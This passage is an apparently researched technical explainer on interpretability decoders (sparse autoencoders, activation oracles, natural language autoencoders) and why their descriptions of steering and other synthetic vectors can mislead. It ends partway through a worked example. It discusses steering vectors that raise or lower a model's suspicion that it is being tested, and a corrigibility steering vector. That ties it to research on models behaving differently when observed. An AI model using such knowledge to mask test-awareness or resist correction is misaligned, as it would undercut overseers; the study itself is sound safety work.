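# What learned activation decoders say about vectors off the natural activation manifold

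## Activations and the decoders trained to describe them

A language model such as Claude or Qwen processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called vectors, that people cannot read directly. An activation decoder is a model trained to turn these vectors into a descriptive paragraph, an answer to a question, or a list of concepts. Researchers train most decoders on vectors that arise when the model reads ordinary text. They also give the trained decoders vectors that no text produced, which they make by subtracting, averaging or rescaling other vectors. The decoders describe these too, but it is far from settled how useful those descriptions are.

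One set of artificial vectors comes from an Anthropic paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). These are steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. They raise or lower the suspicion of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that someone is testing it. To make them, the researchers ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then subtracted the control prompt's internal vectors from the test prompt's. They added the result to the running model and decoded the states that followed.

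Suppose a researcher feeds one of these steering vectors, by itself, to the paper's verbalizer, a language model trained to write descriptions of internal vectors. The verbalizer writes a fluent paragraph about, say, a benchmark question and an examiner. The paragraph reads like the descriptions of ordinary states and fits what the researcher expected. But that vector never occurred in Claude while it was reading anything, and the verbalizer's training included no vector made in that way. The paragraph could be a correct reading, or it could be the sort of thing the verbalizer writes whenever its input is unfamiliar.

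### Vectors inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per token, called an activation. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 numbers each. Activations in larger models have several thousand. A natural activation is one that the unmodified model produces on ordinary text.

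Most decoders read the residual stream, the running vector that passes from each layer to the next. Each layer adds to this vector through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the token's own vector. The residual stream at layer 20 therefore accumulates everything the first twenty layers computed about that token. Researchers usually take activations from a layer somewhat past the middle. *VERS* uses one about 70% of the way through the model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use one at two thirds.

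The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries; the activations in *VERS* have a norm of about 900 on average. Dividing a vector by its norm leaves a vector of length 1, which gives the direction and nothing else. Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the norm of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In 2,048 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

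A good deal of evidence suggests that models represent many concepts as directions, and that adding more of a direction to an activation strengthens that concept in the model. Steering relies on this, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common methods. In Activation Addition, a researcher runs two contrasting prompts through the model, records both activations at one layer, subtracts one from the other, and adds the difference back at a single token while the model generates. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences from many pairs of prompts and adds the mean at every token. Averaging reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording and ideally leaves the contrast that all the pairs share.

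The recipe for a steering vector sets its direction, and the user chooses its length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added steering vectors with lengths of up to a tenth of the model's average activation norm, and Claude's output generally stayed coherent at that size.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest of the trained decoders writes no text at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x, with n numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, define it by two functions:

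encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂(f) = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies σ, a function that sets every value below a threshold to zero. This gives a list of M weights, most of them zero and none negative. M is far larger than n; the dictionaries in the release have from about 16,000 to a million entries. The decoder multiplies each weight by its own dictionary vector, called a feature direction, which is a column of W_dec with length 1. It then adds the results and the constant vector b_dec. When every weight is zero, the output is b_dec.

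Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the non-zero weights and λ is the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of directions at once, which would not help explain the activation. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of between 10 and 150 active features per activation. The activations came from Gemma 3 running on text similar to its pretraining data. For the chat models, they trained the SAEs further on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the models themselves.

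To put a list of feature weights into words, a person or another language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "French text" or "closing brackets". The labels therefore also come from natural activations, though not through the loss.

### Activation oracles

A verbalizer itself produces the words that describe an activation. In the first attempts, researchers put an activation into an unmodified copy of the model and prompted it to say what the activation meant. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) say in *LatentQA* that these methods are often brittle because a mid-layer activation does not look like the word vectors that a language model normally receives as input, so they trained the copy.

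Their training data pair activations with questions and known answers. For example, a model is given an instruction to act as a pirate, followed by a question about the colour of the sky. The decoder receives the resulting activations and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and training raises the probability of the answer "Like a pirate". Sometimes the researchers withheld the instruction's activations, because the decoder could otherwise answer by copying the instruction's words. The activations from the sky question still contain information about the persona, because attention carries it forward from the instruction. OpenAI's o1-preview generated the 16,732 training items, which cover goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

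Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*, which gave the resulting question-answering verbalizers their name. About 64,000 examples reuse the system-prompt questions from *LatentQA*. Another 336,000 turn seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 600,000 need no labels, because the oracle receives activations from a stretch of web text or chat and learns to output the tokens just before or just after it. The oracle is the target model itself plus a small set of extra weights, and training it took about ten hours on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the unmodified model. The team also tried adding SAE feature directions to the training set but left them out after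 mixed results.

In every part of this mixture, the correct answer is a fact about the text that produced the activation, such as what instruction the system prompt contained, whether the review was positive, or which word came next. Training therefore rewards an oracle for inferring the source text or its properties. A steering vector has no single source passage, so this procedure provides no correct answer to train on.

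Later work has changed the training questions more than the basic method. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that many *LatentQA* questions ask for details that the activations do not readily yield, which teaches an oracle to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that activations from the first half might answer. Replacing the *LatentQA* questions with these raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Also using activations from five neighbouring layers, context-prediction text written by the target model and a stronger input signal brought it to 0.435. The training inputs were still the model's activations on text.

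### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, can be trained without the known answers that question-and-answer training requires. It consists of two language models with the same design as the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs a vector ĥ. If ĥ is close to h, the text must have carried, in some form, much of the information in h.

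Plain copies of the target model fail at this. The verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe each snippet. Opus had to name the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words, focusing on what such a model "must be thinking about", rather than write a plain summary. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer therefore first learns to write Opus's guesses, which were based on the text and not the activation. Their style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through all later training.

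After the warm start, both parts train together to minimise the reconstruction error:

L = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖², over activations h and sampled texts z

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as target. The verbalizer affects the error only through the text it samples, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. That penalty and the warm start keep the text readable, since the error term doesn't require the text to be readable or true.

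The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and outputs the mean every time. An FVE of 1 is perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse than that. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, say, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

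The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the paper's models. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen GPUs. FVE is an average over many activations, so a high value doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence in a description is true. The rate of false claims about the input text is substantial, and it stayed roughly flat while FVE rose.

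The reward depends only on direction because the researchers scale every activation to the same norm before they compute errors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward as 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a reconstruction at right angles to the original, and −4 for one that points the opposite way.

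The training method is still changing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, along with a learned average of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer 24 activation. In a short final phase, another language model compares the description with the source text, and training rewards the verbalizer for true claims and penalizes it for false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the check requires a source text, which a steering vector alone does not have.

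### How a vector enters a verbalizer

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, the token's embedding, before its first layer. An NLA verbalizer has a fixed prompt that casts it as a careful AI researcher whose task is to describe an activation vector. The prompt contains one special placeholder token. The program replaces that token's embedding with the activation, scaled to a fixed length, and the model then generates text as usual.

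That fixed length is well above the norm of a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting it near the 75th percentile of activation norms at the relevant layer. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it, but they have not studied this closely. In *VERS* the length is 1,000, while the activations have an average norm of about 900.

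If a steering vector has a norm of 90, a tenth of the usual size, the program multiplies it by about eleven to give it a norm of 1,000, like every other vector. The verbalizer receives no indication that the vector was originally small or that it is a difference between two activations, and its prompt is the same.

The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues use addition in place of replacement. Their prompt gives the number of the layer from which the activations came, then a row of question marks as placeholders, one per vector, then the question. The oracle processes this prompt through its first two layers, and at each placeholder i the program changes the oracle's own state hᵢ to

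hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where vᵢ is the vector to be described. The formula strips vᵢ of its length, gives it the length of hᵢ, and adds the two. The position then holds two vectors of equal size, one from the target model and one that belongs to the question mark.

The choice between replacing and adding the vector seems to be practical. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at that depth, the norms inside the oracle grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition. However, their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 uses replacement at the input and works. Bauer and colleagues report that every run with NLA-style replacement on Qwen3-8B did markedly worse than addition, though they made no formal comparison. They also found that doubling the strength of the added vector helped a little overall and noticeably reduced invented details. They guess that language models tend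 to weight tokens about equally, so a single token that the whole answer depends on needs to stand out.

Karvonen and colleagues also rescale vectors so that the oracle can accept vectors of any origin without separate calibration, including SAE feature vectors and differences between activations. They later gave it differences, which it had never been trained on. The formula makes any non-zero vector acceptable as input by giving it a typical length, but it doesn't change the vector's direction, which may still be unusual.

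### Which vectors the training covers

The NLA's loss is an average over activations from the target model running on a corpus of text. For the Claude models, about 95% of that corpus resembled pretraining data and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open models, half of the vectors in reinforcement learning came from chats. A steering vector is not among these activations, so two verbalizers could reach the same training error and still describe it quite differently. Likewise, two SAEs could reconstruct every natural activation equally well but break the steering vector into different features.

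The standard NLA verbalizer trains only on single activations of one model, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out, and ordinary SAEs likewise fit only activations that the model produced on text. Their outputs for any other kind of vector are generalisations, and a good score on natural activations is at best indirect evidence that the generalisation is sound. Some decoders have had broader training. Bazzani and Mossing trained one NLA variant with a quarter of its examples drawn from averages of 4 to 256 neighbouring activations, and other researchers have trained decoders on feature directions or on differences.

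## Ways a vector can lie off the natural manifold

An activation vector of 2,048 numbers could point in any direction, but the vectors that ordinary text produces are concentrated in a small part of that space. The natural manifold is the region where these vectors are dense, and an off-manifold vector lies where they are rare or absent. Density falls off gradually, so being off the manifold is a matter of degree, and researchers choose where to draw any sharp boundary.

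"Manifold" is a loose word for such a region. In mathematics, a manifold looks like flat space of one fixed dimension around every point, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. Vectors inside language models seem to break this rule. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that rejected the hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and at between 33 and 54 tokens in each of three larger models. These are tiny shares of a vocabulary, but the definition of a manifold must hold at every point. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), argues for a stratified manifold, which joins pieces of different dimension. Both papers study the vectors that enter a model's first layer, so they are only indirect evidence about the mid-layer activations that decoders read.

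For middle layers, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful picture. It fitted up to 32,000 overlapping clouds to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each fit. Each cloud has its own centre and its own ten main directions of variation. Some clouds are narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts. Others cover a broad theme, such as films of various genres, and neighbouring clouds often share a larger subject. If this is roughly right, the natural manifold is thousands of thin patches at different angles, and a vector can fall between patches while staying near the middle of the whole manifold.

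Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, assumed no particular shape for the manifold. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from a Llama model. They use "manifold" to mean whatever region the trained model generates samples from.

### Off the manifold, or outside the decoder's training

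People use "off" or "out of distribution" to mean two different things. A vector can be unlike any activation the target model produces on text, regardless of the decoder, or it can be unlike anything in a particular decoder's training set. Most decoders train on natural activations, so a vector that meets one description usually meets the other, but either can occur without the other.

A feature direction never occurs by itself when a model reads text. Karvonen and colleagues mention earlier decoders that other researchers trained to interpret such directions, and these generalised to directions held out of training. Such a decoder routinely receives lone feature directions, so an ordinary activation would be the unusual input. The averages over neighbouring tokens that Bazzani and Mossing used are a milder case, since no single token position produces them. On averages over wide windows,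 their verbalizer trained partly on averages recovered secret words and injected concepts better than the version trained only on single positions.

Natural activations can also be foreign to a decoder. Luo and colleagues left out the activation at the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens every text, although the model computes that activation on every run. More seriously, the text itself can change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied what happens when an SAE meets text unlike its training text, such as text in another language. The few directions that carry most of the activations' squared length rotate, and the SAE's dictionary stays where it was. They measure the mismatch as

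Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where Π_new is the projection onto the r main directions of the new activations, Π_dict is the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They then prove that projecting onto the dictionary's directions loses at least (γ/2)Δ² more than projecting onto the best r directions would. Here γ measures how clearly the new text's main directions stand out from the rest. So any mismatch costs something, even though every vector involved is perfectly natural.

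The reliability of a description depends more directly on the decoder's training set than on the natural manifold. If a decoder has trained on thousands of feature directions with correct answers, it matters little that no text produces those directions. The natural manifold matters for most decoders because their training examples came from it. It also matters for the target model, whose later layers learned to process natural activations and may respond strangely to anything else.

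### Kinds of departure

It helps to split a natural activation into two parts:

h = m + s

where m is the shared component, nearly the same for every input, and s is whatever is specific to this text and token. Researchers approximate m by the mean activation.

The simplest way for a vector to lie off the manifold is to have an unusual norm. A feature direction, with a length of 1, is far shorter than a natural activation. Difference vectors are usually short too, because the two activations mostly cancel. Steering can instead make a vector too long. Luo and colleagues observed that a steering vector often needs a norm at least as large as the activation's own to work, and the sum can then land well outside the natural region. In one of their examples, the steered model wrote "the determination of the method for" over and over.

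Subtraction also removes the shared component:

(m + s₁) − (m + s₂) = s₁ − s₂

Both activations contain m, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, and no multiple of the difference contains it either. A single feature direction also lacks m unless it points along m.

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of features, each in an amount of zero or more, so an English sentence has zero of the "French text" feature. Subtracting a French sentence's activation from an English one's gives a vector with a negative amount of that feature, which no passage could produce according to the SAE's description.

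A single feature direction, such as the one for "French text", is also unnatural because it lacks the other features that normally occur with it. An SAE represents one activation with many features, because a token in running text has an identity, a grammatical role, a topic and other properties at once.

Features can also be individually normal and jointly impossible. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof for an idealised case. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. Take one activation at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the centre; both lie on the edge. Now build a new vector from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

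(r, r), with length √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

Both coordinates are within their natural ranges, but the vector is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues extend the argument to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. In such a box, the coordinates don't constrain each other, so any combination of natural values is itself natural. They also measured departures from the natural manifold for three common ways of editing activations, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction.

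Last, a vector may have no structure. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost at right angles to the shared component and to nearly every feature. It spreads its squared length about evenly, so any 200 chosen axes receive roughly a tenth of it, while natural activations concentrate theirs on a few axes. A random direction is useful mainly as a control.

Most synthetic vectors lie off the manifold in several of these ways. A steering vector made by subtraction is short, lacks the shared component and contains many features in negative amounts. Averaging many unrelated activations preserves the shared component but removes almost everything else.

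### Measures of distance

The check that needs the least computation compares a vector's norm with the norms of natural activations. It catches raw feature directions and most steering vectors. It does not test direction, so any vector can pass after rescaling. It also wrongly flags some natural activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations with norms far above the usual range.

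A second number, the projection on the mean, shows whether the shared component is there:

p(v) = (v · h̄) / ‖h̄‖

where h̄ is the mean activation. Natural activations have a typical range of values for p, and a difference vector will usually fall near zero. The weakness is plain: add enough of h̄ to a random direction and the sum passes.

Mahalanobis distance uses more of the geometry. It measures how far a vector x is from the mean μ in units of the natural spread along each direction:

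d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much natural activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Mahalanobis distance uses Σ to account for this variation, so a step of length 5 adds little distance where activations vary by 50 and a lot where they vary by 1, while ordinary distance treats the two steps as equal. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to decide how strongly to steer. It takes activations from prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour, sets a cut-off at the 95th percentile of their distances, and adds as much of the steering vector as it can without exceeding the cut-off.

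Estimating Σ in thousands of dimensions takes far more data than researchers usually have. Vogels and colleagues therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and measure distance only within those directions. If an off-manifold vector differs from a natural one only along the discarded directions, both have the same measured distance. Adding a separate term for the component outside the retained directions at least partly fixes this.

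Because d treats all activations as one cloud, it can miss off-manifold vectors near the mean. Over the natural activations, the average of d² equals the number of dimensions, whatever the shape of the distribution, so with 200 retained dimensions a typical natural activation has a distance of about 14. The mean activation has a distance of 0 and falls within any upper limit, although quite possibly no text produces it. If activations form many separate patches, the mean may well lie in a gap between them.

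Fitting a density model addresses that. Shafran and colleagues' clouds give every vector an explicit likelihood:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

The sum runs over the clouds. πₖ is the share of activations in cloud k, and N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) is the density at x of a Gaussian with centre μₖ and covariance Cₖ. A vector in a gap between clouds gets a low value because it is far from every centre. This is probably the best of the four measures for a single vector, but its accuracy depends on the fit. Ten directions per cloud may be too few, and natural activations from a kind of text missing from the fitting corpus will also get low values.

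Luo and colleagues' diffusion model assumes less about the manifold's shape, but they evaluated it on sets of vectors, not individual ones. Their main measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of two sets. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between two samples of real activations was 0.22. The best diffusion model's samples were 0.53 from real activations, and SAE reconstructions were 1.99 away, even though the SAE started from real activations and the diffusion model started from noise. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was narrower: diffusion samples were 5.93 from real activations and SAE reconstructions were 6.91 away, compared with 2.60 between real samples. So even a good decoder for natural activations produces vectors slightly off the manifold.

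We can't tell from any such distance whether a departure matters. Grant and colleagues point out that some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result, however far it moves the activation. They call a departure pernicious if it triggers computations that natural inputs never use, even if those computations produce the expected answer.

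Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can separate the two. They added hidden units to four language models, each with a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reached. The units stay inactive on those prompts and can fire only when an edited activation pushes the later layers out of their usual range. Switching the units off shows which edits relied on them. Liu and Chen then measured how well each distance picks out the bad edits, meaning those that gave the expected answer only because of a hidden unit. They scored this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad edit gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

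Distance to the nearest natural activation scored no higher than 0.62 on any task. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, so the bad edits there were if anything closer to natural activations than the good ones. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring 0.82 in one GPT-2 setting and 0.32 in one Qwen2.5-7B setting.

Liu and Chen's own test does better by forcing every later neuron back into its natural range and measuring how much of the model's decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when individual neurons had left their ranges. In the hardest version, however, Liu and Chen spread the effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural, as in the disc example. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

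These experiments concern the target model's later layers. A verbalizer is also a deep network with computations that its training inputs never triggered, so distance probably doesn't work much better there, though this is an inference. A large distance is a reason to check a description more carefully, but a small distance is only weak evidence that the description is reliable.

### A steering vector that decodes like nothing at all

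Earlier researchers had run steering vectors through SAEs and found features with no apparent connection to the steered behaviour. The reconstructed vectors also often steered worse than the originals. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* and found several departures from the natural manifold causing problems at once.

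Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the assistant consents to being made less helpful to users who don't pay. Each question appears twice, once with the letter of the consenting answer appended and once with the other letter. They recorded the activation at the letter in layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, took the difference between the two activations in each pair, and averaged the differences over 290 pairs. They then gave the result to a public SAE with 16,384 features. That SAE was trained on activations from the pretrained model, so even the unsubtracted chat activations differed slightly from its training data.

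The steering vector's norm was far below those of activations from 200,000 tokens of ordinary text. This matters because the SAE's encoder adds the same offsets, b_enc, whatever the input, before σ sets low values to zero. When the input is small, the offsets dominate. To see how much, Mayne and colleagues also decoded the zero vector, which contains no information whatever and leaves only σ(b_enc). These are the strongest five features for each:

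| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Someone who looked up the labels of the top two features would be interpreting the SAE's offsets. The same two features ranked highest for all seven behaviours the researchers tried, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and the value of feature 4888 was always between 82 and 102.

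The results for the corrigibility vector and the zero vector do not quite match. Feature 12695 has a value of 22.64 for the corrigibility vector but at most 10.74 for the zero vector, where it was not among the top five features. The corrigibility vector must account for the difference. Its result therefore contains some signal, but we can only identify that signal by comparison with the zero vector.

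Mayne and colleagues show why scaling the steering vector to a typical norm does not solve the problem. On ordinary text, activations have a large negative projection on feature 4888, and the SAE learned an offset of 86.20 that cancels it, leaving the feature near zero. (By the encoder's formula, the feature's value for the zero vector should equal this offset exactly. The paper gives 89.06 without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.) The negative projection comes from the shared component, which subtraction removes from the steering vector. Scaling does not restore that component, so the offset remains uncancelled.

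Rescaling a vector can make the reading worse, as a rough calculation from the table shows. The corrigibility vector contributes about 95.04 − 89.06 = 5.98 to feature 4888. Making the vector ten times longer raises that contribution to about 60 and the feature's total to about 149, when it should be near zero. The hallucination vector contributes −7.33, so multiplying it by twelve would bring the feature close to zero, but only by coincidence, because the shared component would still be missing and other features' offsets would remain uncancelled.

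Negative amounts cause a separate problem that restoring the shared component would not fix. The SAE can only report them as zero, so it misses about half of what a steering vector does. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, the ones with the non-corrigible answer. Across the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that changed most did so in the negative direction.

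Some of it comes back in disguise. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative prompts and inactive on the positive ones, so the steering vector contains a negative amount of it, and the SAE reports 0.00. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either kind of prompt. But the directions of the two features have a cosine of −0.82, which means they point in nearly opposite ways. Subtracting one unit of feature 14004 is the same as moving 0.82 units along feature 3517:

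(−1) × (−0.82) = +0.82

The SAE's output therefore shows feature 3517 as present. An explanation of the steering vector would then include this feature's label, although neither set of prompts had much to do with the feature. This error is worse than a missing feature because nothing in the output indicates that it is suspect.

Mayne and colleagues propose to decode both endpoints and subtract afterwards:

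Δf = mean over pairs of [f(a₊) − f(a₋)]

Here a₊ and a₋ are the activations on the positive and negative prompts. The SAE now receives only activations that the model produced, with their shared components in place. The offsets are applied before the subtraction, and a feature's result can be negative, so feature 14004 gets a negative value and feature 3517 stays near zero. The SAE's decoder constant b_dec also cancels.

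This subtraction requires two decodings for every difference, each with its own error. If the two activations are nearly alike, those errors could be larger than the difference. Mayne and colleagues used the subtraction to count negative features, but they left for later work the test that would settle its value, which is whether a vector rebuilt from Δf steers the model as the original does. The method also needs two activations to subtract, so it can't be applied to a feature direction or a steering vector found by optimisation.

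Other researchers have dropped the encoder and searched directly for a few dictionary directions that add up to the steering vector. This avoids the offsets but still leaves a choice between "less of feature 14004" and "more of feature 3517", which describe almost the same movement. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right choice may depend on the activation the vector is added to. The vector would reduce feature 14004 in an activation rich in that feature, but might switch on feature 3517 in an activation without feature 14004.

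How much of this applies to verbalizers is less clear. A verbalizer has no list of features with one offset each, and it can write "less formal" as easily as "formal", so its design doesn't rule out negative amounts. But it has also trained on inputs that nearly always contain the shared component, and we have no more reason to expect good output from it than from an SAE when that component is missing. The failure would also be harder to notice than in an SAE, where the zero vector makes it easy to find, because the verbalizer would still write a fluent paragraph.

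### Why a verbalizer cannot report norm

The rescaling described earlier sets verbalizers apart from SAEs in one respect that is easy to prove. Blasi Núñez and colleagues write it as

N(v) = √d · v / ‖v‖

where d is the number of entries. Now put in a vector ten times as long:

N(10v) = √d · 10v / (10‖v‖) = N(v)

The factor of ten cancels, as any positive factor would, so the verbalizer receives the same input for v and 10v and gives every text the same probability. The descriptions of v and 10v may still differ, but only because the verbalizer samples words at random. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues have the same property, since their formula uses the vector only as v/‖v‖.

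No description from such a decoder can therefore reflect a vector's norm. If a steering vector's description includes "intense suspicion" or "a faint hint of French", the words "intense" and "faint" come from the direction or from the decoder's tendencies. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description reflects the norm, because the NLA's reward also ignores norm. Because N(−v) = −N(v), a vector and its opposite are still different inputs. Unlike these decoders, an SAE receives v and 10v as different inputs, which is why it could decompose a short vector so badly in Mayne and colleagues' study.

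Rescaling thus corrects a vector's norm but leaves every other kind of departure from the manifold. It also hides the size of differences between activations. Suppose fine-tuning has barely changed a model's activation on one prompt, and the difference has a norm of 2, most of it noise. On another prompt, the difference has a norm of 200. Rescaling gives both differences the same norm, and the verbalizer will describe them equally fluently. The zero vector cannot be an input, because the formula would divide zero by zero, so researchers need a different control from the one that exposed the SAE's offsets.

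Rescaling hides a steering vector's strength only when the vector is decoded alone. When the vector is added to a natural activation, a longer one changes the direction of the sum more, and rescaling preserves that change. If the two are at right angles, a steering vector with a tenth of the activation's norm changes the direction by about 6 degrees, and one with an equal norm changes it by 45. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded steered activations of this sort, so their verbalizer could in principle respond to steering strength.

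Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their verbalizer is sensitive to the fixed length to which vectors are rescaled, but that length is a decoder setting. Rescaling discards a vector's original norm, so anyone who needs the norm has to record it first.

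## What would make a description of a synthetic vector true

A researcher can check a description of a natural activation against the text the model was reading. A synthetic vector has no such text. A steering vector may come from hundreds of prompts and a random vector comes from none, so it is unclear what a correct description of either would be about. There are at least four standards for judging such a description, and it can meet some while failing others.

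### Four standards

Suppose a verbalizer receives a vector v and writes "French text".

By the standard of origin, a description of v as French is true if v came from French text, for instance because a researcher averaged activations on French passages and subtracted the average on English ones. This is usually easy to check, since the researcher knows how v was made. But v can contain more than the researcher intended. If the French passages were mostly about cooking and the English ones about politics, v also contains information about cooking.

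Natural association concerns which inputs move the model's activations along v. Writing h(x) for the activation on text x, one simple measure is

A(v) = (mean of v · h(x) over French texts) − (mean of v · h(x) over other texts)

A large positive value supports the description. The measure uses only activations that the unmodified model produces, so it makes sense even if v itself never occurs.

Causal effect concerns what the model does when a researcher inserts v:

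E(v, α, h) = B(h + αv) − B(h)

Here B is some measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the next word is French, and α sets how much of v the researcher adds. The effect depends on v, α and the activation h, so one vector can have many different effects.

The last standard is stability, which means that the verbalizer writes much the same description when it samples again or when v changes slightly. This is the easiest standard to check because it requires no knowledge of v, and a description that fails it is suspect. It is also the weakest, because a stable description can still be false. A decoder that wrote "French text" for every input would be perfectly stable.

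The score that trains an NLA measures whether the text lets the reconstructor recover the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this rewards a description for picking out a state, whether or not it is right about what the state does. They imagine an explanation that links a state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and interprets it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The link to those words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, replacing the interpretation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. The argument seems right, although picking out a state still has some value. The link to apologetic words is a claim about natural association, which a researcher can test.

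### Cases in which the standards disagree

A network with three hidden units shows how far association and effect can separate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define it as follows. It receives a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

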